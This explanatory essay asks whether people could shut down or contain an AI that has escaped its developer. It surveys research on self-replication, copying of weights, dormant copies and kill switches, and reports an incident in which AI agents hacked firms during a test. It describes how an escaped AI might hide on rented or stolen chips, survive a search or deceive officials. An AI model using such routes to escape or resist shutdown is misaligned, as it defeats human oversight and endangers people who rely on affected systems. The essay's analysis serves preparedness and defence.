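# Whether humans could shut down or contain an AI that has escaped its developer's control

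## What escape means and what stopping an escaped AI would involve

An AI system escapes when it starts running or acting on computers that its developer cannot switch off. Those computers might be rented, stolen, or owned by someone who refuses to turn them off. Researchers disagree about whether people could then cut the system off from electricity and hardware, whether they could ever remove the last copy, and how much the attempt would hurt everyone else who relies on the same machines. They argue mostly from scenarios, laboratory tests and the history of ordinary malware.

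The question became pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its experimental agents had hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and several other firms during a supposedly controlled test. The same month, Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* reported that over 1,100 scientists and senior AI employees wanted the US government to back international efforts to control the pace of AI development. A co-founder of Anthropic, a rival developer, told the BBC that AI kill switches may have to become mandatory, according to NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*.

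### What a model needs in order to run

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. Each weight is the strength of a connection between simple processing units in a network. Developers train the model by feeding enormous quantities of text, images and other data through the network, while a program adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. The first and most computationally intensive stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

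Running a finished model is called inference, and it takes far less computing power than training. The chips and machines used for training and inference are called compute. Most of the compute that serves large models is in data centers, buildings that house rows of these machines with their power supply, cooling and network connections.

Far more places could run an AI system than could have trained it, and these places tend to be smaller and harder to spot, according to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper on whether US authorities could cut a rogue system's electricity. Anyone with the file of a model's weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the company that made it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Once they have released such an open-weight model, they cannot shut down every copy,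 even if nothing has gone wrong.

### Two kinds of copying

An agent is a model plus software that gives it tools, such as a memory and a web browser, and lets it work through a long task with little supervision. The software and the model can run on separate machines, so "the AI copied itself" can describe two different events, and different people could stop the copy in each case.

An agent might copy only its instructions and files. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a forum post from March 2026, describes this for agents built on OpenClaw, a free software framework. The text files that distinguish one such agent from another total about 50 kilobytes, so they are trivial to move. The copy starts up on a new server but still sends requests to a model on a company's computers for its reasoning. The company can cut the copy off by refusing those requests, but it first has to distinguish them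 from its ordinary traffic. The post also warns that such agents can switch to another company's model, or to an open-weight model as those improve.

An agent may also copy the model's weights to another machine. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills about a terabyte, or twenty million times the 50 kilobytes of the OpenClaw files. The weights are much harder to copy, but the copy can run without the developer's servers, so the developer cannot stop it by closing an account. Someone who controls the machine, its electricity or its network connection would have to stop it.

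An AI system self-replicates when it sets up working copies of itself on other machines without human help. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current models could not reliably complete key steps of this process. Three months later, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reported laboratory tests in which open-weight models set up working copies of themselves, including their weights, on weakly defended machines. Models that customers can reach only through a company's servers cannot transfer their own weights. Replicating onto well-defended machines outside a laboratory would be harder.

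*Personality Self-Replicators* predicts that copying without weights will cause trouble sooner than copying with them and do less harm, comparable to the harm from computer viruses. Part of the reasoning is that a model able to move its own weights would have to be advanced enough to make a takeover a real risk. The May result weakens this argument, because the models that Air and colleagues tested on copying their own weights were fairly small and well behind the leading systems of the time. Copies that carry their own weights might therefore turn out to be common and not very capable.

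### Rogue AI and loss of control

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer and its operator, in ways neither intended. The term does not cover a stolen model directed by a criminal, because that person controls the system and police or courts can act against them. It also does not cover an ordinary malfunction in a product that its company can still turn off.

Loss of control is defined less consistently. Two publications from RAND, a US research organisation, word it differently. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, defines it as any event in which AI systems operate "in ways not intended by developers or users and outside human control", and calls the system responsible a rogue AI. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*,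 define it as people's failure to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a stricter definition, which covers only scenarios where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly ...".

Suppose an agent escapes from a test and runs on a stranger's server for an afternoon, until the stranger unplugs the machine. Vermeer's definition would count this as a loss-of-control event, but the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* would not, because regaining control took almost no effort. Under Somani and colleagues' definition, the answer would depend on whether the incident could have led to a catastrophe.

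The stricter wording of "loss of control" suits the worst outcomes, but it partly settles by definition whether people could stop an escaped AI, since a system that people can stop easily never qualifies. "Escape" avoids this problem because it refers only to the event, not to what follows. Loss of control in the strict sense is then one possible result of an escape, and researchers disagree about whether it is a likely one.

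People can also lose control of an AI that hasn't escaped. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts a situation as loss of control only if there is "no clear path to regaining control", and includes scenarios in which people passively hand control over to AI systems. In those scenarios, shutdown may be difficult because people have come to depend on the system or can't agree to turn it off, rather than because they have to find copies on stolen machines.

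Experts also disagree about how likely any of this is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios, but still recommends that institutions keep watching for the abilities that would make them possible. A low estimate can inform how much to spend on preparation, but it gives little indication of whether a response to an escape would work.

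### The stages of a response

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) takes the routine that computer-security teams use to respond to intrusions and adapts it to AI. Its sequence of steps closely follows the incident-response guide from NIST, the US standards agency.

1. Detection: somebody notices that something is wrong.
2. Verification: investigators establish that the cause is an AI system outside human control, rather than a human intruder, an ordinary fault or a false alarm.
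3. Containment: responders stop the system from spreading and acting, even if copies of it survive.
4. Eradication, which Gruetzemacher also calls threat neutralization: responders remove every copy that could start the system again.
5. Recovery: people restore whatever the incident and the response have broken.

An early failure can undermine every later step. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. But verification delays the response, and the more disruptive a countermeasure is, the more certain a government will want to be before using it.

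Containment targets what the system needs to operate. Gruetzemacher lists data centers, networks, power, factories and robots, and thinks an AI would need all five to function at global scale, though fewer might be enough for it to operate locally. Responders can therefore act against a system without knowing exactly where it is, for example by shutting down a whole region's network, but this cuts off everyone else in the region too. Gruetzemacher thinks such indiscriminate disruption may well be necessary, and it is the source of most of the worry about collateral damage.

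Containment is easy to mistake for eradication because both can look like success at first. In 2021, law enforcement agencies from eight countries jointly seized the servers of Emotet, a family of malicious software, and made arrests. Within a year Emotet was spreading again, according to a footnote in *Personality Self-Replicators*. The parallel is loose because Emotet was a tool of human criminals, and people who escape arrest can rebuild, whereas with a rogue AI the danger would be a surviving copy.

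In Gruetzemacher's account, if containment is lifted before eradication, a dormant copy restarts along with the network and data centers, perhaps with information about how the last response went, and the response has to begin again. The surest remedy he identifies is to leave some or all of the restrictions in place indefinitely, or to replace the affected computers and networks. He thinks it unlikely that anyone would do this unless the damage had already come close to threatening human survival. A government that has contained a rogue AI would therefore have to decide when to lift restrictions that do harm every week, without being able to prove easily that the last copy is gone.

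Proposals for these stages repeatedly include three kinds of tool. A kill switch is any mechanism prepared in advance to stop an AI system quickly. The simplest is control over computing power. Nicolas Papernot, a computer-security specialist at the University of Toronto quoted by NDTV, says that whoever deployed an agent can stop it by cutting off its compute. He adds that this becomes harder to do as daily life depends more on AI, because legitimate uses stop as well. A circuit breaker is a kill switch that trips automatically when a set condition is met and that operators can reset afterwards. Stock exchanges use one to halt trading in a crash, and nuclear reactors have a similar device for rapid shutdown. Counter-AI is software or AI that people release to hunt down a rogue AI or deny it compute. Vermeer examines two versions and considers both speculative.

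### The located, scattered and entrenched cases

How hard these stages are depends mainly on where the escaped system runs and how capable it is. Most of the scenarios researchers consider fall into three cases.

In the located case, the system runs on known machines whose operator cannot or will not stop it. Colgan and colleagues give the example of a mid-sized firm that licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations, and runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a shared data center. Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospital systems and utilities, and begins to extract payments. The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's developer has no control over the adapted agent or the hardware, because the licence never provided for any. Detection is slow, but once the attacks are discovered, the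 machines can be located, and the remaining task is to get someone with the power to turn them off to do it.

In the scattered case, copies run on many rented or stolen machines, and nobody has a complete list of them. Papernot's example, in the NDTV article, is an AI that spreads a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. Responders would have to interrupt every copy at the same time, "device by device by device". Gruetzemacher describes a similar population of modestly capable agents across cloud services and consumer devices, which is difficult to eradicate because the agents are everywhere and keep replicating. If all the copies call one company's model, that company can disable them all from its own offices, but there is no such central point if each copy carries its own weights.

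In the entrenched case, a highly capable system has spread worldwide and actively resists removal. Vermeer assumes roughly this kind of system, one that is globally distributed or about to be, is tied into key digital and physical systems, can keep running without human maintainers, and imminently threatens human well-being on a large scale. In a RAND crisis exercise, uncontrolled AI agents have spread through the world's digital infrastructure and taken over robots, drones and the control systems of water and power supplies. Nothing like this has happened. The case matters because the most drastic countermeasures, such as shutting down the internet or detonating nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics, make sense only against a threat this severe.

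A single incident could also move from one case to another. Gruetzemacher describes a short window just after a highly capable system escapes, when it still depends on identifiable machines and has not yet set up any reserves. Colgan and colleagues similarly qualify their own analysis, saying that a shutdown is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue a shutdown order. A system that has been located may therefore move before a court reaches a decision.

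People probably disagree about shutdown partly because they are picturing different cases. But some disagreement remains even when they agree on the case, and researchers take three broad positions. Some hold that people could cut off an escaped AI because it would still depend on chips, electricity and networks that people own. Others hold that nobody could fully remove a system that had spread widely enough, or that removing it would do ruinous damage to the societies that tried. A third group, including Gruetzemacher, holds that the outcome depends on what governments and companies have built, agreed and rehearsed before the escape.

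## The case that an escaped AI could be stopped

An escaped AI would still depend on chips, electricity, networks and eventually repairs, all of which people control. The most capable models need expensive hardware that few organisations own. If the first systems to escape have limited abilities, people can stop them and learn from them before facing stronger ones. Defenders have far more computing power than an escaped AI could easily steal, and some of that power runs AI systems that are still under control. Governments can order owners to switch machines off, seize the machines if the owners refuse, and over the years restrict who gets new chips.

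These claims come from different people, and someone who holds one may reject another. Vermeer, for example, thinks an AI would have to manage without human maintainers before it could threaten humanity's existence, a condition that is hard to meet. But he also concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has already spread around the world.

### Chips, electricity and repairs

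Disks fail, cooling pumps wear out, and power stations need fuel and crews. Robots can't yet do all the work of maintaining and running this equipment without people, so an AI that killed its maintainers today would soon stop running. Vermeer argued in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025) that it would be harder for AI to cause human extinction than many people assume. Stopping an escaped system should be easier still, because people can cut the power to the machine it runs on without outwitting the program.

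*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that an AI in control of a society could make people do its physical work. It could order one part of the population to kill another, or trick a small group into building weapons. It would also have no reason to hurry, since it could wait until it no longer needed anyone.

This objection assumes that the AI has already taken control. Before then, it would have to pay, deceive or threaten people to get their help, and any of them might refuse or report it. A more ordinary version of the objection is harder to answer, because an escaped AI could be maintained by people who don't know they are helping it. Data-center technicians replace a failed disk without asking whose program was using it, and the company keeps the machine running as long as somebody pays the bill. They can use their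 control of the hardware against the AI only once they know which machines to turn off.

In the AFP article that NDTV carried in September 2026, two computer scientists describe where this control starts to fail. Hussein Abbass of the University of New South Wales divides AI systems into three levels of complexity. He considers an emergency shutdown "theoretically and practically possible" at the first level, where the system is centralised and entirely under its operator's control. At the other two, AI programs have permission to act on other software, files, machines or whole systems, and stopping everything becomes much more difficult. Papernot also sees shutdown becoming harder once a program is allowed to act outside the environment where it started. This problem can arise even if the AI steals nothing, because an agent with access to its customers' computers may have left other programs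 running there when its operator shuts it down.

Thierry Poibeau of CNRS, the French national research centre, adds that nobody could switch off AI as a whole, because too many companies and services are involved. People can shut down a specific system if they control the machines and services it depends on. The optimistic view depends only on this narrower claim.

### The cost of running a capable model

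A model whose weights fill a terabyte won't run on a hijacked laptop or home router. It needs several specialised chips working together, and the businesses that own these chips monitor how customers use them because every hour costs money. An escaped model of this size would have to either stay on such hardware, where an owner might notice it, or hand its work to a smaller model that runs in more places but can do less.

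The main difficulty is that far more places can run a model than could have trained it. Developers also keep getting the same performance out of smaller models, so an ability that requires a rack of specialised machines one year may fit on a single server a few years later. An AI that rents its machines and pays on time also looks like any other customer.

Defenders can reply that their own models improve too, so a system small enough to hide will usually be behind their best ones. That helps if the escaped system has to compete with those models directly, but it doesn't protect a hospital with ten-year-old software, which an AI well behind the leading systems might still be able to break into. High running costs limit where the strongest systems can hide, but they don't stop weaker ones from doing damage.

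### Whether the first systems to escape will be weak

Learning from early escapes works only if AI improves slowly enough for people to fix what went wrong before the first catastrophic escape.

Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives a reason to expect that people would have time to stop an escaped AI. He criticises the hypothesis that self-improving AI systems would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, arguing that it rests on implausible assumptions about growth. For instance, if each improvement is harder to find than the last, a more capable AI may need all of its extra ability just to keep progress steady.

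Thorstad wrote before AI systems did much of the coding at AI companies. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* covers this newer arrangement, in which thousands of researchers work alongside AI systems that first take over coding and simple experiments, and perhaps later more of the research. Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity's future, notes that coding may not be what holds research back. Even AI that could replace every human research skill might run into growing complexity or fundamental limits. He considers this gradual process somewhat safer because people can stay involved and correct mistakes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, describing AI as a "normal technology" whose effects will be comparable to the internet's and will arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt. If they are right, defenders will have years to build each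 new ability into their own security.

Aguirre, in *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power, not grant it*, expects the opposite. He argues that AI has several concrete ways to improve itself, and the step from human-level AI to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would be much faster than people commonly assume. If so, the second or third escape might already involve a system nobody could handle.

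Evidence is mixed on how capable the first systems to escape will be. The models that copied their own weights in Air and colleagues' laboratory tests were fairly small. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were experimental systems at one of the leading companies, so the most advanced models can cause serious incidents early too. Defenders can study both events, but they can't learn much from either about how long they have to act on what they find. They will also learn mostly from the escapes they notice, which may be the least skillful ones.

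### Defences built on mathematical and physical limits

Even if progress is fast, some things may remain impossible for any intelligence. *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), by RAND's Edward Geist and Alvin Moon, proposes a preliminary framework for identifying such limits. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater build on RAND's earlier work on limits to ask how defenders could use them. They draw on limits from three areas: how much computation a problem requires, how much information a message reveals, and what an AI can do to the physical world.

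Vermeer and Heitzenrater take their method from ordinary computer security. An engineer starts with primitives, which are basic building blocks that rest on mathematics or physics, and combines them into protocols, which are rules for how the blocks interact. Practices keep the result usable by people. A threat model is an exact description of what the attacker can do. They treat superintelligence as an extreme threat model so they can ask which primitives would still hold.

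In the paper's example, Alice sends Bob a message and an AI called AIvan tries to read it. The first assumption is that AIvan can find stored keys, so the defenders move the keys offline. As AIvan's assumed abilities grow, eventually including the discovery of new physics, the defenders add shielding that blocks electromagnetic signals and then encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Their last defence is a one-time pad.

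A one-time pad is a string of truly random bits, as long as the message, that Alice and Bob share in advance and use only once. Alice flips each bit of her message where the pad has a 1 and leaves it alone where the pad has a 0. If AIvan intercepts four encrypted bits, Alice could have sent any of sixteen messages, and for each of them exactly one pad would have produced those four bits. Since every pad is equally likely, seeing the encrypted bits doesn't change the probability that she sent any particular message. More intelligence doesn't help AIvan, because the encrypted bits contain no information about which message she sent.

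Most security is weaker than the one-time pad's. Encryption designed against quantum computers relies on certain problems being too hard to solve, which mathematicians believe but have not proved. Several writers think people read too much into this kind of hardness. *10 quick takes about AGI* explains that results in computational complexity theory mostly concern methods guaranteed to solve every case of a problem. An AI may only need to solve the cases it meets, or to find a good enough answer. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, adds that a small advantage in intelligence can produce a disproportionately large advantage in results. These are good objections to the claim that AI will always be weak, but they don't apply to the one-time pad, because its security doesn't depend on a problem being hard.

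A pad doesn't protect a message if AIvan can persuade Bob to read it aloud. Vermeer and Heitzenrater call people side channels, meaning routes around a security system. They argue that persuasion is uncertain and risks exposing the AI, and they suggest requiring several people to approve sensitive actions and splitting a secret so that no single person holds all of it. Suppose an AI has a one-in-five chance of persuading any one guardian. If five guardians must all agree and they decide independently, its chance falls to (1/5)^5, or about 1 in 3,000. But if one forged emergency could fool all five, the chance stays close to one in five.

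It is hard to say how easily an AI could persuade its guardians. *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argues that chaos limits what any mind can predict, perhaps including how people behave. In a chaotic system, tiny errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every hour, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only about ten hours. But a manipulator doesn't need a perfect forecast, and a commenter on the piece objects that these limits leave plenty of room for AI to do better than humans. In role-playing games over a decade ago, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI trying to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it, and he often won, though not always.

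Critics of this approach, which they call hardening, also point out that human attackers have already defeated several of these safeguards. The Stuxnet malware, for example, reached machines in Iran's nuclear programme that had no internet connection. The critics doubt that anyone could protect every weapon, water system, power plant and self-driving car, and they warn that the work might take years when AI progress leaves only months. But they see a major advantage in hardening, because defences around the targets would work against any attacker, including a criminal using an open-weight model that no developer can recall.

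Mathematical limits can also work against defenders. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca, Abeliuk, Rahwan and colleagues, 2021) argues that total containment is impossible in principle. Suppose a program called Harm could inspect any other program and always determine correctly whether running it would hurt people. A second program could run a harmless computation T and then hurt people if T finishes. To judge this second program, Harm would have to determine whether T finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every possible T, so Harm cannot exist.

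The proof rules out a perfect inspector, but defenders can still refuse to run programs they don't understand, and they can cut a machine's power without predicting what its software would have done next. Vermeer and Heitzenrater want to make attacks slower, more expensive and easier to detect, though they don't promise perfect defence. Once an AI has escaped, slowing it down may matter most, because it gives people time to find its machines and switch them off.

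### More compute on the defenders' side

If an escaped system took over 1,000 chips and its developer reassigned 50,000 training chips to the response, the defenders would have fifty times as much compute. They could run many copies of models at least as good as the one that escaped, and use them to search logs and to find and fix software flaws. The escaped system would have to plan, hide and copy itself using the chips it had stolen.

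This lead could be much less useful than the ratio suggests. An attacker needs only one way in, while defenders have to protect everything, and a fix does nothing until somebody installs it. Aguirre also worries about speed, and compares people trying to control advanced AI to a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the rate of the company. At that rate, a day spent waiting for a court order would give the company fifty days to act. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that physics allows minds to think tens of thousands of times faster than humans. It adds that being strongly superior in only one or two respects may be enough for a decisive advantage.

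The best reply is that the defenders' AI systems can be just as fast. If small advantages produce disproportionate results, the side with more machines and newer models should benefit too. But people would have to let those systems act without waiting for approval each time, and the systems would have to be trustworthy. Copies of the escaped model may share whatever fault made it escape. Vermeer points out that counter-AI also carries this risk. The argument from greater compute is therefore most convincing for work that people can check or safely automate, such as scanning for intrusions and blocking suspicious accounts.

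### Law, force and the supply of chips

Police can enter a data center, and courts can order its owner to shut it down. An escaped AI may be able to move itself elsewhere, but it cannot move the data center out of a government's reach. Governments could also weaken the AI over time, because chips fail or become obsolete and only a few factories can make the most advanced ones. By tracking new chips and checking how buyers use them, governments could make it steadily harder for the AI to replace the chips it loses. This would do little in the first week of an emergency, because the chips already in use would keep working.

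It is uncertain how well such powers would work. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) surveyed 24 US-based experts because nobody knew which legal and policy measures would most reduce the risk. Somani and colleagues found that governments lack a common framework for analysing and responding to loss of control.

Force is also less useful across borders. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, criticises a proposal for rival states to deter each other from racing for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. The essay argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. In his study of worldwide measures, Vermeer likewise set aside conventional strikes on power and computing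 infrastructure because they would be difficult to carry out globally.

But the sabotage proposal concerns a project that the host government wants to protect. If a rogue AI were attacking Chinese hospitals from a Chinese data center, China's government would have its own reasons to turn it off, and no foreign missile would be necessary. Shutting it down would be harder if the host government didn't believe the warning or thought it could use the system for its own ends.

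### Which escapes the argument covers

An escaped AI can be stopped when people know which machines it is running on, because somebody nearby can cut off their electricity. If the operator refuses, a government can force a shutdown, provided that it has the legal power and acts before the AI moves to other machines. The AI's intelligence matters less here than in the other cases because the people stopping it don't need its cooperation. Vermeer left local measures such as cutting power to data centers out of his study, but he considers them likely to be critical to an overall strategy.

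If the copies are scattered, humans' ownership of the machines and advantage in compute support the case for containment much better than the case for eradication. If each copy sets up an average of 0.8 new copies before defenders remove it, a population of 1,000 would shrink to about 107 after ten rounds. At an average of 1.2, it would grow to about 6,200. Defenders can therefore reduce the population without a complete list of copies, by making machines harder to break into or by finding copies sooner. Their advantage in compute should help with both, at least against systems of modest ability. But this calculation leaves out dormant copies, which defenders would still have to find even though humans own every machine.

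The argument fails against an entrenched AI, largely because of how researchers describe entrenchment. An AI that maintains itself doesn't need human upkeep, and one that controls key infrastructure may have more compute than its opponents and be able to stop governments from using theirs. The optimistic view therefore depends on people stopping an escaped AI before it gets this far.

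## The case that it could not be stopped, or only at ruinous cost

People who doubt that anyone could stop an escaped AI often conflate two claims. The weaker is that an AI about as capable as a person would be hard to remove completely, even if governments made a serious effort. The stronger is that humans could not recover from the escape of an AI far more capable than they are.

The modest claim could be true even if the strong one is false. Police have never wiped out organised crime, yet it doesn't run most countries. To defend the modest claim, someone has to show that copies of the AI could survive a search, but the strong claim requires showing that the AI would beat people who knew about it and were using everything they had against it.

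Some definitions blur the difference between an AI that people can't remove and one they can't control. *Uncontrollable AI as an existential risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls an AI uncontrollable if it can "circumvent or counter nearly all human measures to correct its decisions" or restrict its influence, and argues that such an AI needn't be superintelligent. But an AI that merely hides well has defeated only one of those measures, removal. People could still close its accounts, repair the software flaws it exploits and refuse to do business with it.

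Whether people could shut down an AI also depends on who relies on it. The essay *Un-unpluggability* argues that how hard a system is to unplug depends on the society around it as well as on the system itself. The same program might be easy to turn off in a laboratory and very hard to turn off once hospitals and banks depend on it.

### Why copies would survive a search

The modest claim starts from the fact that running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, he writes, but a cluster of only a few can run it. If one copy needs eight chips, an escaped AI could keep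 going with control of only eight. Governments could concentrate on large data centres to prevent new training runs, but to prevent every copy from running, they would have to monitor clusters small enough to fit in an office.

Deleting a model is difficult even before it escapes. Training a leading model leaves many copies of its weights, because developers run many instances on different chips and save snapshots along the way. The developer's own staff could extract the weights from secure hardware more easily than an outsider could. Even a country that had deleted every copy would struggle to prove it to a rival, and Barnett describes verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem. He is writing about a model whose developer has records and knows where its machines are. After an escape, responders would also have to search machines whose owners might not know they held a copy.

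The few copies that responders miss matter because they can replace the rest. Suppose responders find 9,990 out of 10,000 copies. If the remaining ten double every week, there will be 10,240 copies after ten weeks. This assumes that nobody uses those ten weeks to fix the flaws or close the accounts that the first 10,000 relied on.

People could also relaunch the AI. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie and Gédéon, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a self-replicating AI whose weights are already public. Even if every large cloud company restarted all its machines, somebody could download the model and launch it again.

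Eradicating the AI would also leave behind the knowledge of how to train a similar model. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years at the low end of that range, and about 28 at the high end. The range is too wide for a government to predict how long it would have before somebody could build a replacement on a small cluster.

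Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the option to restrain AI development and rates how reversible each one is. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a dangerous model's weights and the release of an AI that can run and copy itself without people. He rates some political obstacles as reversible, such as states refusing inspections, and others as difficult to reverse, such as society's dependence on AI. These ratings are his own judgement, and they concern restraint on AI development. For a release, "almost impossible to reverse" means that nobody could take it back, but people might still be able to limit what the released AI does. He allows that some self-replicating systems could spread widely while remaining far from able to cause large-scale harm. He says that shutdown "could prove extraordinarily difficult" only if the system is also catastrophically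 dangerous.

### What it would cost to reach every copy

If responders can't find every copy, they could try to shut down everything a copy might run on or communicate through. Segerie and Gédéon object that the world's logistics depend on the internet, so stopping it would gradually starve cities. They add that an AI could lie dormant on local computers until the network came back. Because a dormant copy is just a file, it could stay there longer than people could go without supplies of food and medicine. Vermeer likewise concluded that an internet shutdown would severely disrupt essential services and probably wouldn't be fully effective.

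This is a good argument against trying to reach every copy at once, but a much weaker one against measures that reach most of them. A cloud company can close suspicious accounts without shutting down the internet, and a copy that stays dormant to avoid detection isn't attacking anyone in the meantime. Governments have to choose between a ruinous shutdown and surrender only if the active copies are so dangerous that missing a few is unacceptable.

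The other obstacle is that somebody has to give the order, and a capable AI might deceive, bribe or threaten the people in charge. An AI of roughly human ability could try this too, but human criminals already bribe and blackmail officials, and each attempt would reveal the AI to someone who might report it. This premise therefore supports the strong claim more than the modest one.

Officials might hesitate even if the AI never contacted them. Barnett, writing about limits on AI development, expects their visible drawbacks to grow as AI becomes part of the economy, the armed forces and people's private lives. Investors will have funded data centers on the assumption that AI keeps improving, and companies will lobby to protect that investment. An escape could make those companies more cooperative, since the rogue AI might be attacking their customers. But a cloud company that had to switch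 off thousands of innocent customers to stop one guilty one would still lose money, and so would the customers.

### The exchange over self-replicating AI

Segerie and Gédéon illustrate the danger with a chip that rents for $1 an hour. If a copy of the AI can reliably earn more than that without human help, it can pay for its own upkeep and eventually for another copy. The number of copies then grows exponentially, though Segerie and Gédéon expect the growth to level off at some point. They think the earliest versions will probably be quite stupid, and that people could stop them if they caused too much disruption. They worry more about an AI that can also adapt, by hiding successfully and resisting shutdown. They put a 60% probability on such an AI setting off an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control.

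A commenter replied that a rogue copy might struggle to earn enough to pay for its compute. Companies will run similar agents under human control, and competition between them should push the price of AI services down towards the cost of the compute. A rogue copy that paid the normal price for its chips would then have no money left to run a second copy. This argument doesn't apply to stolen compute. A copy running on stolen machines pays nothing for them, but it must avoid being noticed by their owner, who has good reason to look if the machines are expensive.

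Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought that the post exaggerated the threat. He argued that an AI of roughly human ability would have to operate at the fringes of society while people tried to find it and shut it down. To stay relevant, it would have to improve itself as quickly as the leading companies improved their models, with far less compute. If it grew large enough to spend large sums, it would also have to fool the police. Ngo granted that a superintelligent AI could do all of this, and that the result would be terrible. For weaker systems, he was more worried about the millions of models that people would deliberately deploy, including on sensitive work.

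Other participants objected that a rogue AI wouldn't need to match the companies' research if it could steal their newer models. That is possible, but an AI that could repeatedly break into the industry's best-defended companies would have unusual abilities, so the objection is no longer about the roughly human-level system that the modest claim describes.

The clearest defence of the modest claim comes from Hjalmar Wijk, who assesses threats at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. His side of the debate is on the Alignment Forum page *All of Hjalmar_Wijk's Comments + Replies*. Assuming the AI has money, he sees its remaining obstacles as obtaining chips, keeping them running and staying ahead of the people trying to shut it down. He says that very many chips are untracked and many sellers ask few questions. Even if the United States and its allies became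 much stricter, some other country might keep looser rules. He also points out that governments have found insurgent groups and hacker networks very hard to eliminate, even after spending a lot of money. He thinks the AI would not need superhuman ability to do any of this.

Wijk said people could certainly limit the scale of rogue AI operations. He did not claim that rogue AIs would get even 5% of the world's specialised chips, and he expected their position to worsen over time as governments and companies took more care over who received new chips. He also denied that the ability to survive would by itself let an AI take over or do significant damage. He thought it would probably also need much greater abilities, many more resources, or a role people had already given it somewhere important, such as the military.

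In one of his calculations, a hypothetical ten-terabyte model would need about 160 data-center chips, far more than the few in Barnett's example. This suggests that size would hold back the most capable systems. Barnett puts the largest open-weight models at around one terabyte, so both figures may be right for different models.

Wijk also concluded that if tests show an AI couldn't handle the security work needed to avoid shutdown, developers have a fairly strong argument that it wouldn't be dangerous as an independent rogue agent. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, agreed, but added that such an AI might still cause serious problems inside the company that made it, because developers may give their systems a great deal of access with few controls.

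Nobody in this exchange had observed a self-replicating AI outside a laboratory. The later tests in which models copied themselves onto weakly defended machines make the modest claim more plausible, but nobody tried to find and remove those copies. Wijk's point about untracked chips is more persuasive than his comparison with insurgents, who have families, supporters and knowledge of the local terrain. A rogue AI would have none of these unless people chose to help it.

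### Whether people could contain what survived

A single surviving copy could spread again, as Segerie and Gédéon worry, but by then people would have learned from the first outbreak.

Suppose that twenty dormant copies wake up each week, and that each active copy makes 0.8 new ones on average before defenders remove it. Each copy that wakes would then lead to five copies in total, including itself (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ...). Defenders would have about 100 copies to remove each week, possibly for many years, but the number wouldn't grow. If the average rose to 0.95, the same twenty would lead to 400 copies a week. At 1 or above, the number would keep growing until the AI ran out of machines.

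Defenders can therefore contain the AI even if they never eradicate it, as long as they keep that average below one. Cybercrime is a reasonable comparison. People still use banks, even though cybercrime has never gone away and costs companies and governments a great deal.

What would remain might be worse than a nuisance. One participant in the LessWrong debate doubted that a self-replicating AI would immediately lead to a loss of control without widespread robots, but thought it could harm the digital world as much as a major solar flare. Banks could fail, and people might have to treat almost any connected device as compromised.

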